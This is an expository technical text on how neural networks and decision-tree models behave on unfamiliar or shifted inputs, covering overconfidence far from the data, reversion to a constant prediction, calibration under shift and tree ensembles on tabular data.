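Temperature scaling, a popular correction for overconfidence, divides all the scores by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 10, the confidence at x = 5 falls to 0.73, but it still reaches 0.99995 at x = 50, ten times further out than without scaling. Scaling also lowers the confidence to 0.55 at x = 1, where the network may have been right to be confident.

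Some other classifiers avoid the problem altogether. A radial basis function network scores an input by its closeness to stored examples $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}.$$

Far from every example, all the terms shrink to nearly zero, so all the scores are nearly equal and each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let A be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest example satisfies

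$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}.$$

With two classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, an input 2.5 units from the nearest example gets between 49% and 51% for each class. (Decision trees behave differently again, because their output stops changing beyond the last split.)

The theorem assumes inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by multiplying images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident about them. The median factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 pictures and only 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. When the researchers clipped the values to that range, networks trained on four datasets still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images. Scaling up random noise is therefore a good way to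 find images that fool a network, even though cameras don't produce images this way.

### A default for unfamiliar inputs

The same networks were less confident on ordinary pictures of unfamiliar things. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 0.949 on its own test images and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. Its confidence on the house numbers is still far too high, but the drop is in the right direction, and Kang and colleagues proposed that it is part of a more general pattern.

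They define the optimal constant solution as the single output that would minimise the average training loss if the network couldn't see the input:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i).$$

For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, the best constant prediction is the share of each class in the training data. Suppose 70% of the training examples belong to class A and 30% to class B. A constant prediction that gives A the probability p has an average loss of −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). This is 0.693 at p = 0.5, 0.765 at p = 0.9 and lowest, at 0.611, at p = 0.7. A network that reverted completely to this prediction would label every unfamiliar input A with a confidence of 0.7. If 70% of those inputs were As, it would be perfectly calibrated, despite using no information from the inputs. If only 10% were As, it would be badly overconfident, with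 a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.1.

To test the idea, Kang and colleagues trained models on seven image datasets and one text dataset, then evaluated them on shifted versions. Some shifts were artificial, such as blurred faces, and others were natural, such as sketches of objects the network had learned from photographs, or skin images from patients in another country. The researchers used three loss functions: the usual one for classification, squared error, and one for which the network predicts both a number and how uncertain it is.

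The size of each shift was measured with an OOD ("out-of-distribution") score. A simple classifier is trained to tell the training inputs from the shifted ones, and the score is the average probability it gives that the shifted inputs are shifted. A score of 0.5 means that it can't tell them apart, and 1 means that it always can. As the score rose, the models' outputs generally came closer to the optimal constant solution with all three losses. For the third loss, that solution has a large predicted uncertainty, and the models' predicted uncertainty grew. It would have fallen if shifted inputs merely made every output smaller.

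The OOD score measures how easy it is to tell two datasets apart, which is not quite the same as how hard the new one is for the network. Kang and colleagues point out that a subset of the training data with one distinctive feature would get a high score, although the network should do well on it. The evidence from text is weaker than the evidence from images. The only text dataset was a set of Amazon reviews, and they made its shift larger by keeping only the reviews that the model had misclassified. Models are often less confident about their mistakes anyway, so some of the movement towards the constant may come from this selection.

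Kang and colleagues attribute this to the later layers, whose trained weights respond most strongly to the few directions that matter for the training data. The internal features of an unfamiliar input point partly in other directions, so the signal shrinks further at each layer. That leaves mainly the contribution of the biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input is. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. They observed the shrinkage with rotated digits, with noisy CIFAR-10 images, and in a larger network trained on ImageNet.

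They also proved a version of this for simplified deep networks, in which each layer's weights respond almost entirely to a single direction after training. But in that model, the final bias depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes, so it matches the optimal constant solution only if those examples have about the same mix of classes as the rest.

The 70/30 example shows what shrinking features would do to one input. The biases alone must give A a lead of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Suppose that the features of a typical B contribute −4 to the gap between the scores of A and B:

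| Share of the feature signal that remains | Score gap, A minus B | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −3.15 | B | 0.96 |
| 90% | −2.75 | B | 0.94 |
| 50% | −1.15 | B | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.45 | A | 0.61 |
| 0% | 0.85 | A | 0.70 |

The constant prediction that the network defaults to is cautious only on average. As its output moves toward this default, the network changes a right answer to a wrong one, and its confidence in the wrong answer then rises from 0.5 to 0.7. This rise would not occur if the classes were evenly balanced. Fine-tuned language models show a comparable default on unfamiliar questions, and their default answer can be a plausible guess.

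Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. Digits altered with the gradient-sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, described earlier, produced larger features than the originals and outputs further from the constant, as expected from a method that searches for changes to which the weights respond strongly. The other exception was a network that estimated people's ages from their faces. It drifted towards its default when the pictures were blurred, but when they contained impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, it instead gave higher ages as the noise increased. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, reversion depends on what a shift does to the features that the network uses, since blur removes wrinkles and noise adds something that resembles them.

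### Length and direction

Adding a second input to the earlier example shows how one network can behave in both ways. The score gap is still 2x₁, so the second input has no effect. At (1, 0), the gap is 2 and the confidence is 0.88. Rotating the input vector to about (0.1, 0.995), without changing its length, reduces the gap to 0.2 and the confidence to 0.55. Multiplying the rotated vector by 50 raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to 0.99995.

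Hein and colleagues let the input's length grow without limit, so even a weak response to a direction eventually becomes a large one. The shifts that Kang and colleagues studied keep pixel values within their normal range and mostly change the direction of the internal features. Most realistic shifts to images are of this kind, but other data, such as sensor readings or bank balances, can be many times larger than any in the training data.

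Layer normalisation also protects transformers, the networks behind language models, against growing length. It subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides the result by their standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that every score computed after such a step stays within fixed bounds, so confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 1. Batch normalisation, an older method that rescales with statistics from the training data, gives no such protection. A language model's input cannot be scaled up in any case, because it consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

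*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that, in infinitely wide networks that predict a number, a single layer normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every training set and every input. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. The guarantee covers networks trained to convergence by gradient descent, and the expectation is an average over random starting weights. The architecture alone doesn't guarantee bounded outputs, because other weights that fit the training data equally well can give arbitrarily large ones.

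Layer normalisation also helped networks of ordinary size. Ziomek and colleagues trained small networks to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger proteins. Networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variation in that property among the larger proteins, and a network without it explained 31%. On proteins like those in the training data, all of them explained about 60%.

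A network with bounded outputs can still be wrong and highly confident, since even a score gap limited to 10 allows a confidence of 0.99995. Normalisation also lets the direction of the features change, which may be why Kang and colleagues found much the same shrinkage with layer normalisation, with batch normalisation and with neither. Ziomek and colleagues suggest a further link between the results. When inputs have very many dimensions, the training examples are nearly at right angles to one another, so the arrangement of data that makes outputs explode becomes unlikely, and a wide network's response is nearly constant over much of the space at moderate distances.

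### Calibration as the shift grows

A small shift usually leaves an input too close to the training data for either limit to be very informative. In the 70/30 example, losing a tenth of the feature signal lowers the confidence only from 0.96 to 0.94. But accuracy may fall a lot if the shift removes a shortcut that the network relied on. Calibration depends on whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy, and neither theory predicts whether it does.

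Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort N predictions into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\, \bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin b. If 60 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and another 40 have 0.70 and 0.50, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11. The measure treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so it needs a second figure to show which of them is present.

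Ovadia and colleagues found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that temperature scaling works on familiar data but often fails under even a moderate shift, as Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues recount in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026). For some years the standard view was that networks start out overconfident and become more so as the shift grows.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that this no longer held for some newer image classifiers. They compared three older designs with three newer ones on the damaged photographs of ImageNet-C. The older models' ECE rose steadily with the severity of the damage. The newer models started out underconfident, and their ECE fell as the images got worse. The pattern was the same for natural images. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set of Recht and colleagues, the older models' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051, while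 the newer models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037.

Confidence rose relative to accuracy in both groups, so the newer models' improved calibration does not show that they detected the shift. Suppose a model is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 77%, and a shift lowers these figures to 74% and 72%. The gap shrinks from nine points to two because accuracy falls more than confidence, which partly cancels the model's original underconfidence.

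Correcting a model's initial underconfidence can make its calibration worse under distribution shift. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of one newer model, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016 on ordinary ImageNet photographs. But at the two highest levels of image damage, every correction that Hekler and colleagues tried on another newer model, EVA, left it worse calibrated than no correction did. At the highest level, temperature scaling increased EVA's ECE by 0.034. Presumably, the corrections removed the underconfidence that had been offsetting the overconfidence caused by the shift.

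When the researchers fine-tuned networks on images of skin lesions and then damaged the test images, the older pattern also came back, and calibration error rose with the error rate in every design they tested, including ConvNeXt. They conclude that the good behaviour on ImageNet comes from pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures rather than from the design.

Lehmann and colleagues found much worse calibration in satellite images. They took 16 image encoders, some pretrained on satellite or aerial images and others on ordinary photographs, and trained a simple classifier on the output of each. Then they added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels. On clear images, the average accuracy was 84% and the expected calibration error (ECE) was under 0.04. Accuracy fell to 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth, where cloud covered the whole picture.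 At the fifth level, every encoder had an ECE of at least 0.32, and the error was nearly always overconfidence. Motion blur did less damage. Accuracy was 66% at the third level, and the ECE was below 0.2 for 13 of the 16 encoders.

These figures are hard to reconcile with a general tendency to revert to the constant. The four datasets have between 10 and 45 classes, so if the classes were roughly balanced, a network that reverted to the class frequencies would have a confidence of about 10% or less. If its accuracy were 15%, its ECE would be small. Lehmann and colleagues offer a possible reason for the difference. Encoders pretrained on satellite images were more overconfident than the others, and their features changed less under corruption, though they lost just as much useful information. If the features hardly change, the classifier on top receives nearly the same input, so nothing lowers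 its confidence. The evidence is a correlation, and there was an exception: the features of one encoder, Panopticon, changed just as little, but it was the least overconfident of all.

The ranking of the 16 encoders by calibration on clear images was almost unrelated to their ranking under the third level of cloud (rank correlation 0.07), so it could not be used to pick a safe encoder in advance. Temperature scaling, fitted on clear images, barely changed the satellite encoders' average ECE under that level of cloud, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. Averaging several classifiers helped somewhat. A classifier based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. All these encoders had fixed weights, and fine-tuning them might give different results.

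Artificial clouds are also harsher than most changes a deployed system encounters. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compares 420 trained models under natural shifts on eight tasks, including mammograms from a new scanner and wildlife photographs from new places. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, both before and after the shift, and averaging several models also helped. For a single model, the most effective step was to add a few unrelated images, pictures of textures, to the data used to fit the calibration correction. This worked with every correction tested. But improving calibration under shift often worsened it on ordinary data.

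### Remedies and their limits

If a network is too confident about unfamiliar inputs, one can train it not to be. Hein and colleagues mixed noise images into the training data in equal numbers and added a penalty for confidence on them:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\log \max_k p_k(z)\Bigr],$$

where z is a noise image and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In a stronger version, they searched around each noise image for the nearby one that made the network most confident, and penalised that. For the CIFAR-10 network, the average confidence was as follows:

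| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise penalty | Worst-case noise penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 (similar photographs, other classes) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Worst-case noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

The penalty hardly affected accuracy on CIFAR-10. It worked very well on noise and helped a good deal on house numbers, but it did nothing for photographs that resemble the training data but show other things. A small shift is closer to this last case than to noise. The theorem still holds after such training. The network again reached 99.9% confidence on enlarged noise, though the noise had to be enlarged by a median factor of 45.3 instead of 8.1.

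Another approach adds an extra class for "none of these" and trains it on a collection of unrelated images. In a ReLU network the score of this class is also piecewise linear, so along a given ray one of the ordinary classes may still win. Rashid and colleagues removed this possibility by computing the extra score from the squares of the network's final features G(x),

$$z_{\text{none}}(x) = w^\top G(x)^2 + b,$$

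with every weight in w positive. Suppose there is a single feature g, an ordinary class scores 2g, and the extra class scores 0.1g² − 5. At g = 2 the scores are 4 and −4.6, and the ordinary class wins easily. Beyond g ≈ 22 the extra class wins, and its lead keeps growing. Rashid and colleagues proved that under this design no ordinary class can reach a confidence that tends to 1, however far the input moves.

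One test used noise multiplied by 10,000 and a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images. The new method accepted none of the noise inputs, while standard networks accepted at least 99.4%. An extra class without the squares gave results that varied widely between training runs. On realistic unrelated images, the squares made little difference. For CIFAR-10, the new method wrongly accepted 6.0% of these images, the plain extra class 5.7% and a standard network 51.1%. The improvement over the standard network came from training on unrelated images, and the guarantee had no detectable benefit in these tests. This would be expected if features shrink on realistic unfamiliar inputs, because their squares would shrink even faster and leave the extra class's score close to its bias.

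The method did improve calibration under milder shifts. Rashid and colleagues used it to fine-tune a digit classifier, and on digits rotated by more than 30 degrees it had the lowest calibration error of the methods they compared. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the best method was a simpler one that trains the network to give all classes equal probability on unrelated images.

Kang and colleagues used this default to make a network abstain. In their setup, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining earns nothing. The network learns to predict the reward for each option, and the program picks the one with the highest predicted reward. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, and for abstaining it is 0. A network that falls back on these averages will therefore abstain. An ordinary classifier falls back on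 the class frequencies and has no option to abstain.

The network can abstain before its outputs have fully reverted to the constant. If the predicted reward for the best class moves in a straight line from +1 towards −3.5, it drops below zero after 22% of that distance. On four image datasets, the reward-predicting networks abstained more often as the shift grew, and their lead over ordinary classifiers in reward earned widened. On unshifted data the two earned about the same. Kang and colleagues don't claim that this is the best way to decide when to abstain, and it works only if the outputs do move towards the constant. Worst-case perturbations push the outputs away from it, and so did impulse noise in the pictures of faces. A heavier penalty for wrong answers would make the network abstain sooner, but also more often on familiar inputs that it could have answered correctly.

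## How decision trees behave under the same shifts

Decision trees and ReLU networks both divide the input space into regions. A tree's output is constant within each region, while a network's scores keep changing at a steady rate, which is why the network's confidence can approach 1 far from the training data. Researchers have compared the two under many kinds of shift because trees are the standard tool for tabular data, such as loan applications or hospital records, where each row is a case and each column is a feature.

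### How a tree makes a prediction

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input. Each test compares one feature with a fixed threshold, for example by checking whether an applicant's income is below 30,000, and the result determines the next test. The last test leads to a leaf, which holds a fixed value. For predicting a number, this is usually the average label of the training examples that reached the leaf, and for choosing a class, it is the share of each class among those examples.

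A single tree is often inaccurate, so practitioners combine many of them into a tree ensemble. A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the examples, drawn with replacement, and averages the results. Boosting adds trees one after another, and each new tree corrects some of the error that remains. März and Rasul (2024), in *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees*, give the update that popular programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost use:

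$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \nu\, w_{q(x)}, \qquad w_j = -\frac{\sum_{i \in I_j} g_i}{\sum_{i \in I_j} h_i + \lambda}.$$

Here q(x) is the leaf that x reaches in the new tree, and $I_j$ is the set of training examples in leaf j. $g_i$ and $h_i$ are the first and second derivatives of the loss for example i, ν is a learning rate, and λ keeps the leaf values small. For the squared error ½(y − F)², $g_i$ is the current prediction minus the label and $h_i$ is 1. With λ = 0, the leaf value is therefore the average remaining error of the examples in the leaf, and the new tree adds a fraction ν of it to the prediction.

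### Beyond the last threshold

Suppose an input moves outwards along a ray from the origin. Each test in a decision tree compares one feature with a fixed number, so its result can change at most once along the ray. An ensemble has a finite number of tests, so beyond some point no result changes, each tree stays at the same leaf, and the ensemble's output is constant.

A forest's outputs also stay within the range of the training labels, because each leaf holds an average of labels and the forest averages the leaves. A boosted model's output is bounded too, since it is a sum of finitely many leaf values, but it can fall outside the range of the labels. Suppose the training data contain three houses. One has neither a garden nor a garage and costs 100,000. The other two cost 200,000 each, one with only a garden and the other with only a garage. With a learning rate of 1, a first tree that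 tests for a garden predicts 150,000 without one and 200,000 with one. A second tree that tests for a garage then adds 50,000 to houses that have one. The model therefore predicts 250,000 for a house with both, more than the price of any house in the data, and more trees that test for a garden or a garage would bring the prediction close to 300,000. That may well be a sensible estimate, but a forest trained on these houses could not predict more than 200,000.

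Because each leaf outputs a constant, a decision tree can't continue a trend beyond its training data. Suppose the training data follow y = 2x at each integer x from 0 to 10, and the tree has a separate leaf for each example. The tree then predicts 20 for every input above 9.5.

| Input x | Tree | Straight line | Right answer if the trend continues | Right answer if it levels off at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
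| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 200 | 200 | 20 |

At x = 20, the tree is wrong by 20 if the trend continues, and the straight line is wrong by 20 if the trend levels off. The eleven training examples give no reason to expect one outcome over the other. A random forest would do slightly worse than the tree in both cases. About 35% of its trees are trained on random samples that omit the example at x = 10, so those trees return 18 or less, and the forest returns about 19.

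The trend often does continue in forecasting. März and Rasul mention a shop that launches a sales campaign and expects to sell more than it ever has. One common remedy is to remove the trend first, forecast it with another model, and use trees for the rest. Another is to put a straight line in each leaf instead of a constant, which LightGBM offers as an option. A tree with the line y = 2x in its last leaf would return 40 at x = 20, which would be wrong if sales levelled off. März and Rasul's method uses trees to predict the coefficients of a forecasting formula. If the trees return 1.05 as the ratio of each week's sales to the last, the forecasts grow by 5% a week and soon pass every value in the training data, even though the trees' output stays at 1.05.

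A network can also gain the tree's protection against extreme inputs through simple clipping. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) clips every numerical column to the range between its 5th and 95th percentiles before giving it to any model. If x were clipped to the range from 0 to 10, the straight line in the example would also return 20 at x = 20. Clipping can therefore remove much of the difference between the two kinds of model far from the data.

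### Full confidence and sudden changes

A decision tree's output can stay constant far from the training data and still be fully confident. Suppose the training examples from x = 0 to 4 belong to class B and those from 5 to 10 belong to class A. A single test with a threshold of 4.5 separates them, and each leaf contains only one class. The tree then gives A a probability of 1 at x = 5, at x = 10 and at x = 10,000, regardless of the distance from the training examples.

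In a forest, the threshold varies a little from tree to tree, so the trees may predict different classes at x = 4.5. At x = 10,000, nearly all of them predict A. The forest's confidence is therefore higher far outside the training data than in the middle of it. Boosted trees turn their sum into a probability in much the same way as a network does, so a score of 4 in a two-class problem gives a confidence of 0.982, which stays the same however much farther the input moves from the training data. Kang and colleagues found that networks' predictions often drift towards the overall class frequencies on unfamiliar inputs, but none of these tree models does this.

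The single tree also changes its answer abruptly. With full confidence, it predicts B at x = 4.499 and A at x = 4.501. A network's output can be steep, but it is continuous, so a small enough change to the input has a small effect on the scores. An ensemble spreads the jump over many trees, which helps only if the input is not close to many thresholds at once. Suppose a score of 4 comes from 200 trees that contribute 0.02 each, and each would contribute −0.02 if some feature moved slightly past a threshold. Moving all those features past their thresholds changes the score to −4 and reverses the answer, because the small effects add up much as they do in a weighted sum.

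### Trees under worst-case perturbations

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven kinds of model and found that boosted trees and a random forest were the easiest to fool with small changes to an image. They trained the models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels. Two linear models got 1.5% of the test images wrong, and the other five, including the boosted trees, the random forest and a neural network, got only 0.20% to 0.25% wrong. The researchers then took 100 test images that all seven models classified correctly and looked for the nearest image that would change each model's answer. The boosted trees and the forest were the easiest to fool by all four measures of distance used: the number of pixels changed, the sum of the changes, the straight-line distance, and the largest change to any one pixel.

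Kantchelian and colleagues could find the smallest change exactly for the trees. An image affects a tree ensemble only through the results of the tests, so the search runs over combinations of results instead of all possible images. A solver treats each test as a yes-or-no variable. It requires the results to be consistent (a pixel below 0.3 must also be below 0.5), selects one leaf in each tree, and looks for the nearest combination that reverses the sign of the total. They proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, but the solver found exact answers for these ensembles.

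They had no such method for the neural network, so they used a gradient search. This may miss the smallest change that fools the network, which could therefore be easier to fool than it appeared. That weakens the comparison between the trees and this network, but the trees also did worse than models for which the solver gave exact answers. One of those models was equivalent to a shallow neural network, and its results were very similar to the deeper network's. The evidence against trees is therefore fairly strong for this task, though it comes from one pair of digits, and trees are not the usual choice for images.

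Kantchelian and colleagues also tried to make boosted trees harder to fool. Before adding each tree, they altered up to 28 pixels in every training image to make the current ensemble do as badly as possible, then trained on both the original and altered images. Over 1,000 rounds, this produced more than 11 million altered images. The new ensemble was slightly more accurate on ordinary images and was the hardest of all the models to fool by changing a few pixels. By the other three measures of distance, it was easier to fool than the original ensemble, so the training protected it only against the kind of change it was trained on.

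Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, changed how the tree chooses its tests. Ordinary training picks the feature j and threshold η that give the highest score S, a measure of how well the test separates the labels. They pick the test with the best score after the worst permitted change to the data:

$$(j^*, \eta^*) = \arg\max_{j,\,\eta}\; \min_{|x_i' - x_i| \le \epsilon}\; S\bigl(j, \eta, \{(x_i', y_i)\}\bigr),$$

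where each feature of each example can move by at most ε. Only examples within ε of the threshold can cross it, so the method favours thresholds with few examples nearby. In their illustration with ten points, one test classifies eight correctly, but every point lies so close to the threshold that an adversary could make all ten wrong. Another test classifies only seven correctly, but no permitted change affects those seven. The robust method picks the second.

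Chen and colleagues tried this on ensembles of 200 boosted trees that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Changes that looked like faint noise fooled the ordinary ensembles. Fooling the robust ones took much larger changes, and in one altered digit a person could vaguely make out the shape of an 8. Fragile thresholds therefore come partly from ordinary training, which doesn't account for how close the examples are to the threshold.

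### Accuracy under natural shifts

For both trees and networks, worst-case tests are a poor guide to performance under everyday changes. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 tasks under more natural shifts. The methods included boosted trees, several kinds of network, and training procedures meant to protect networks against shifts. In one task, a model predicts whether a pupil will answer the next question correctly, and the test pupils attend schools that were not in the training data. In another, it predicts diabetes in people of a different race from those it was trained on.

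No method consistently did better than boosted trees on the shifted data, but the boosted trees still lost a median of 5.1 percentage points of accuracy over the 15 tasks. Their accuracy fell by 34.5 points on pupils from new schools and by 1.3 points when they predicted income in a different region. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which well-tuned standard models lost a significant amount of accuracy, so these figures probably overstate the harm from a typical shift.

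Accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy on the shifted one had a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and methods. Miller and colleagues found a similar relation for images, but they compared models under one shift at a time. The 0.81 figure is weaker evidence because it combines 15 tasks and may partly reflect that easy tasks tend to stay easy. The change in the mix of labels was also closely related to the loss of accuracy. Together with accuracy on the original distribution, it accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy under shift.

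Some of the protective training procedures reduced the gap between original and shifted accuracy, but mainly by lowering the original accuracy. A model that falls from 84% to 80% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 90% to 80%, but it is no better on the shifted data and worse on the original data. A comparison of robustness therefore needs both the drop in accuracy and the accuracy on the shifted data.

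*Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives stronger evidence for trees. It divided the people in each of eight datasets into four groups, mostly by race and sex, and measured each model's accuracy on the group it predicted least accurately. Across more than 340,000 configurations of 17 kinds of model, tree ensembles matched or beat methods designed to improve accuracy for that group. There were two apparent exceptions, but the differences were too small to be statistically significant. Trees also took far less computing time to train. On the largest dataset, about 12,000 configurations of XGBoost took one day on an ordinary processor, while 3,250 runs of one of the specialized methods for neural networks took 58 days on a graphics processor.

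The shift in that comparison is fairly mild, because all four groups were in the training data and only their proportions changed. The experiments also don't establish why trees have an advantage for the worst-served group. Gardner and colleagues think it probably follows from trees' high overall accuracy on tables. It might also come from the way trees divide the data, or from combining many models, which people can also do with networks.

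### Missing columns

A table can also lose a column, for example when a sensor fails. In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained models on 12 datasets and then removed columns from the test data. They filled each missing column with its average from the training data, or its most common value if it held categories. At each split on that column, a tree then sends every row down the same branch.

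Tree models lost more of their accuracy than most networks did. With 40% of the columns missing, XGBoost lost 21.8% of its original accuracy on two-class problems, LightGBM lost 19.2%, CatBoost lost 10.5%, and a plain neural network lost 6.2%. On tasks where the models predicted a number, CatBoost's error grew by 64% and the plain network's by 7.6%.

Yet CatBoost had the lowest average rank for error of the 20 models on those tasks, while the plain network came tenth. Both results can hold because the models started from different errors. An error of 10 that rises by 64% reaches 16.4, which is still lower than an error of 20 that rises by 7.6% to 21.5. A model that ignored its inputs would lose no accuracy when they were removed, and some of the networks that lost least were already mediocre on the complete data.

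Not all tree models had this advantage. Over all the tasks and numbers of missing columns, CatBoost had an average rank of 4.8 (lower is better), compared with 8.8 for the plain network and more than 13 for XGBoost and LightGBM. Two language models adapted for tables ranked better than CatBoost but could handle only the classification tasks. The choice of program and how the missing values are filled in may matter as much here as the choice between trees and networks.

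### Drift over time

Many businesses train a model on past data and use it on future data, but researchers usually test models on rows picked at random from the same period. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) collects eight industrial datasets in which the test rows come later than the training rows. The tasks include predicting loan defaults, how long a restaurant needs to cook an order, and when grocery deliveries will arrive. An ensemble of networks that first expand each number into a longer list of features performed best on average. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost came next, ahead of a single network of the same kind, and the random forest did much worse.

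To see how much time mattered, Rubachev and colleagues repeated the comparison with random splits of the same size. On six of the eight datasets, XGBoost's advantage over networks was smaller when the test rows came later than the training rows. They suggest that trees may be less robust to drift, or that trees use information that random splits leak. A random split can put rows from just before and just after a test row in the training set, but a deployed model would have no rows from after the one it is predicting.

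*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) found that some of this result depends on how one divides the data before the test period. *TabReD* trains on the oldest data and uses more recent data to choose between versions of a model, so the most recent data never enter training. Cai and Ye instead trained on the most recent data and used older data to choose, which improved performance by an average of 2.18% across 11 methods. Dividing the data randomly improved performance by almost as much, but the results varied far more from run to run.

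In Cai and Ye's comparison, the best method under the original division was TabM, a network that imitates an ensemble. Under the new division, CatBoost had the best average rank, followed by XGBoost and then TabM. The new division improved XGBoost by 2.06%, the network that expands each number by 0.75%, and a plain network by 3.50%. These results don't support a general rule that either trees or networks handle drift better, and in several cases the more recent training data made as much difference as the choice of model.

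Networks can also miss patterns over time in the data. Cai and Ye found that the internal features of a plain network largely lost the seasonal cycles and the trend in the original columns. Giving the network the date as waves with daily, weekly, monthly and yearly periods, with an optional trend term, improved it by 1.31%. Adding the raw date as a number slightly reduced its accuracy.

### Why trees do well on tables

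These comparisons suggest that much of the trees' strength under shift comes from their ordinary accuracy. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) investigates where that accuracy comes from. The study used 45 datasets, with up to 10,000 training rows in the main comparison, and left out data that changed over time. Its results therefore concern inductive biases, the kinds of rule a learning method tends to produce when several would fit the data, and don't directly measure robustness to shift.

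When Grinsztajn and colleagues smoothed the labels in the training data, decision trees became much less accurate, while the accuracy of neural networks hardly changed. The trees had apparently learned sharp changes in the labels that the networks had missed. A tree's answer changes in steps, which makes it fragile near a threshold but can help when the true answer also changes in steps, as when a benefit stops at a certain income.

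Networks were also more sensitive to useless columns. Removing the less important half of the columns barely affected boosted trees, while adding columns of random numbers widened the gap between trees and plain networks. A tree can ignore a column by never testing it, and then shifts in that column can't affect its answer. A network usually gives every column at least a small weight, so shifts in irrelevant columns can still affect its answer.

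The most striking experiment rotated the data, replacing each column with a mixture of all the columns. Trees did better than networks on the original data but worse on the rotated data. A tree tests one column at a time, which works well if each column means something by itself, such as age or weight. Rotation turns a simple rule about age into a rule about a combination of columns, which a tree needs many small steps to approximate. The plain networks were unaffected because their training procedure treats all rotations of the data alike. This is a handicap on the original data, since the network has to learn from the examples which directions matter.

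The gap on ordinary data has narrowed since then. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues compared boosted trees, networks and TabPFN on 1,815 datasets. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a transformer pretrained on millions of artificial tables so that it can predict on a new table without further training. When each kind was represented by its best model, boosted trees won on 31.6% of the datasets, networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%.

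Jiang and colleagues used random splits and did not tune the models to each dataset, so their results do not show which kind of model would do best under a shift. Trees tended to do best when the columns had lopsided distributions, with a few values much larger than the rest. A tree's threshold test depends only on the order of the values, so a test for income above 30,000 gives the same result for a million as for a billion. Networks tended to do best on larger tables with more categories, and TabPFN on smaller tables.

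### Trees that predict words

One can also build a language model from decision trees. Each tree would test the preceding words, and each leaf would hold a probability for every word in the vocabulary. A context unlike anything in the training text would still reach a leaf, so the model would always produce a next word, as a neural network does.

Researchers built language models from decision trees decades ago. *A Tree-Based Statistical Language Model for Natural Language Speech Recognition* (Bahl, Brown and colleagues, 1989) used a tree to predict the next word from the previous 20, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. *Random Forests in Language Modeling* (Xu and Jelinek, 2004) combined many randomly grown trees. These models helped speech recognisers choose between possible words and were not meant to write text or answer questions, but they too had to assign probabilities to possible next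 words in every context.

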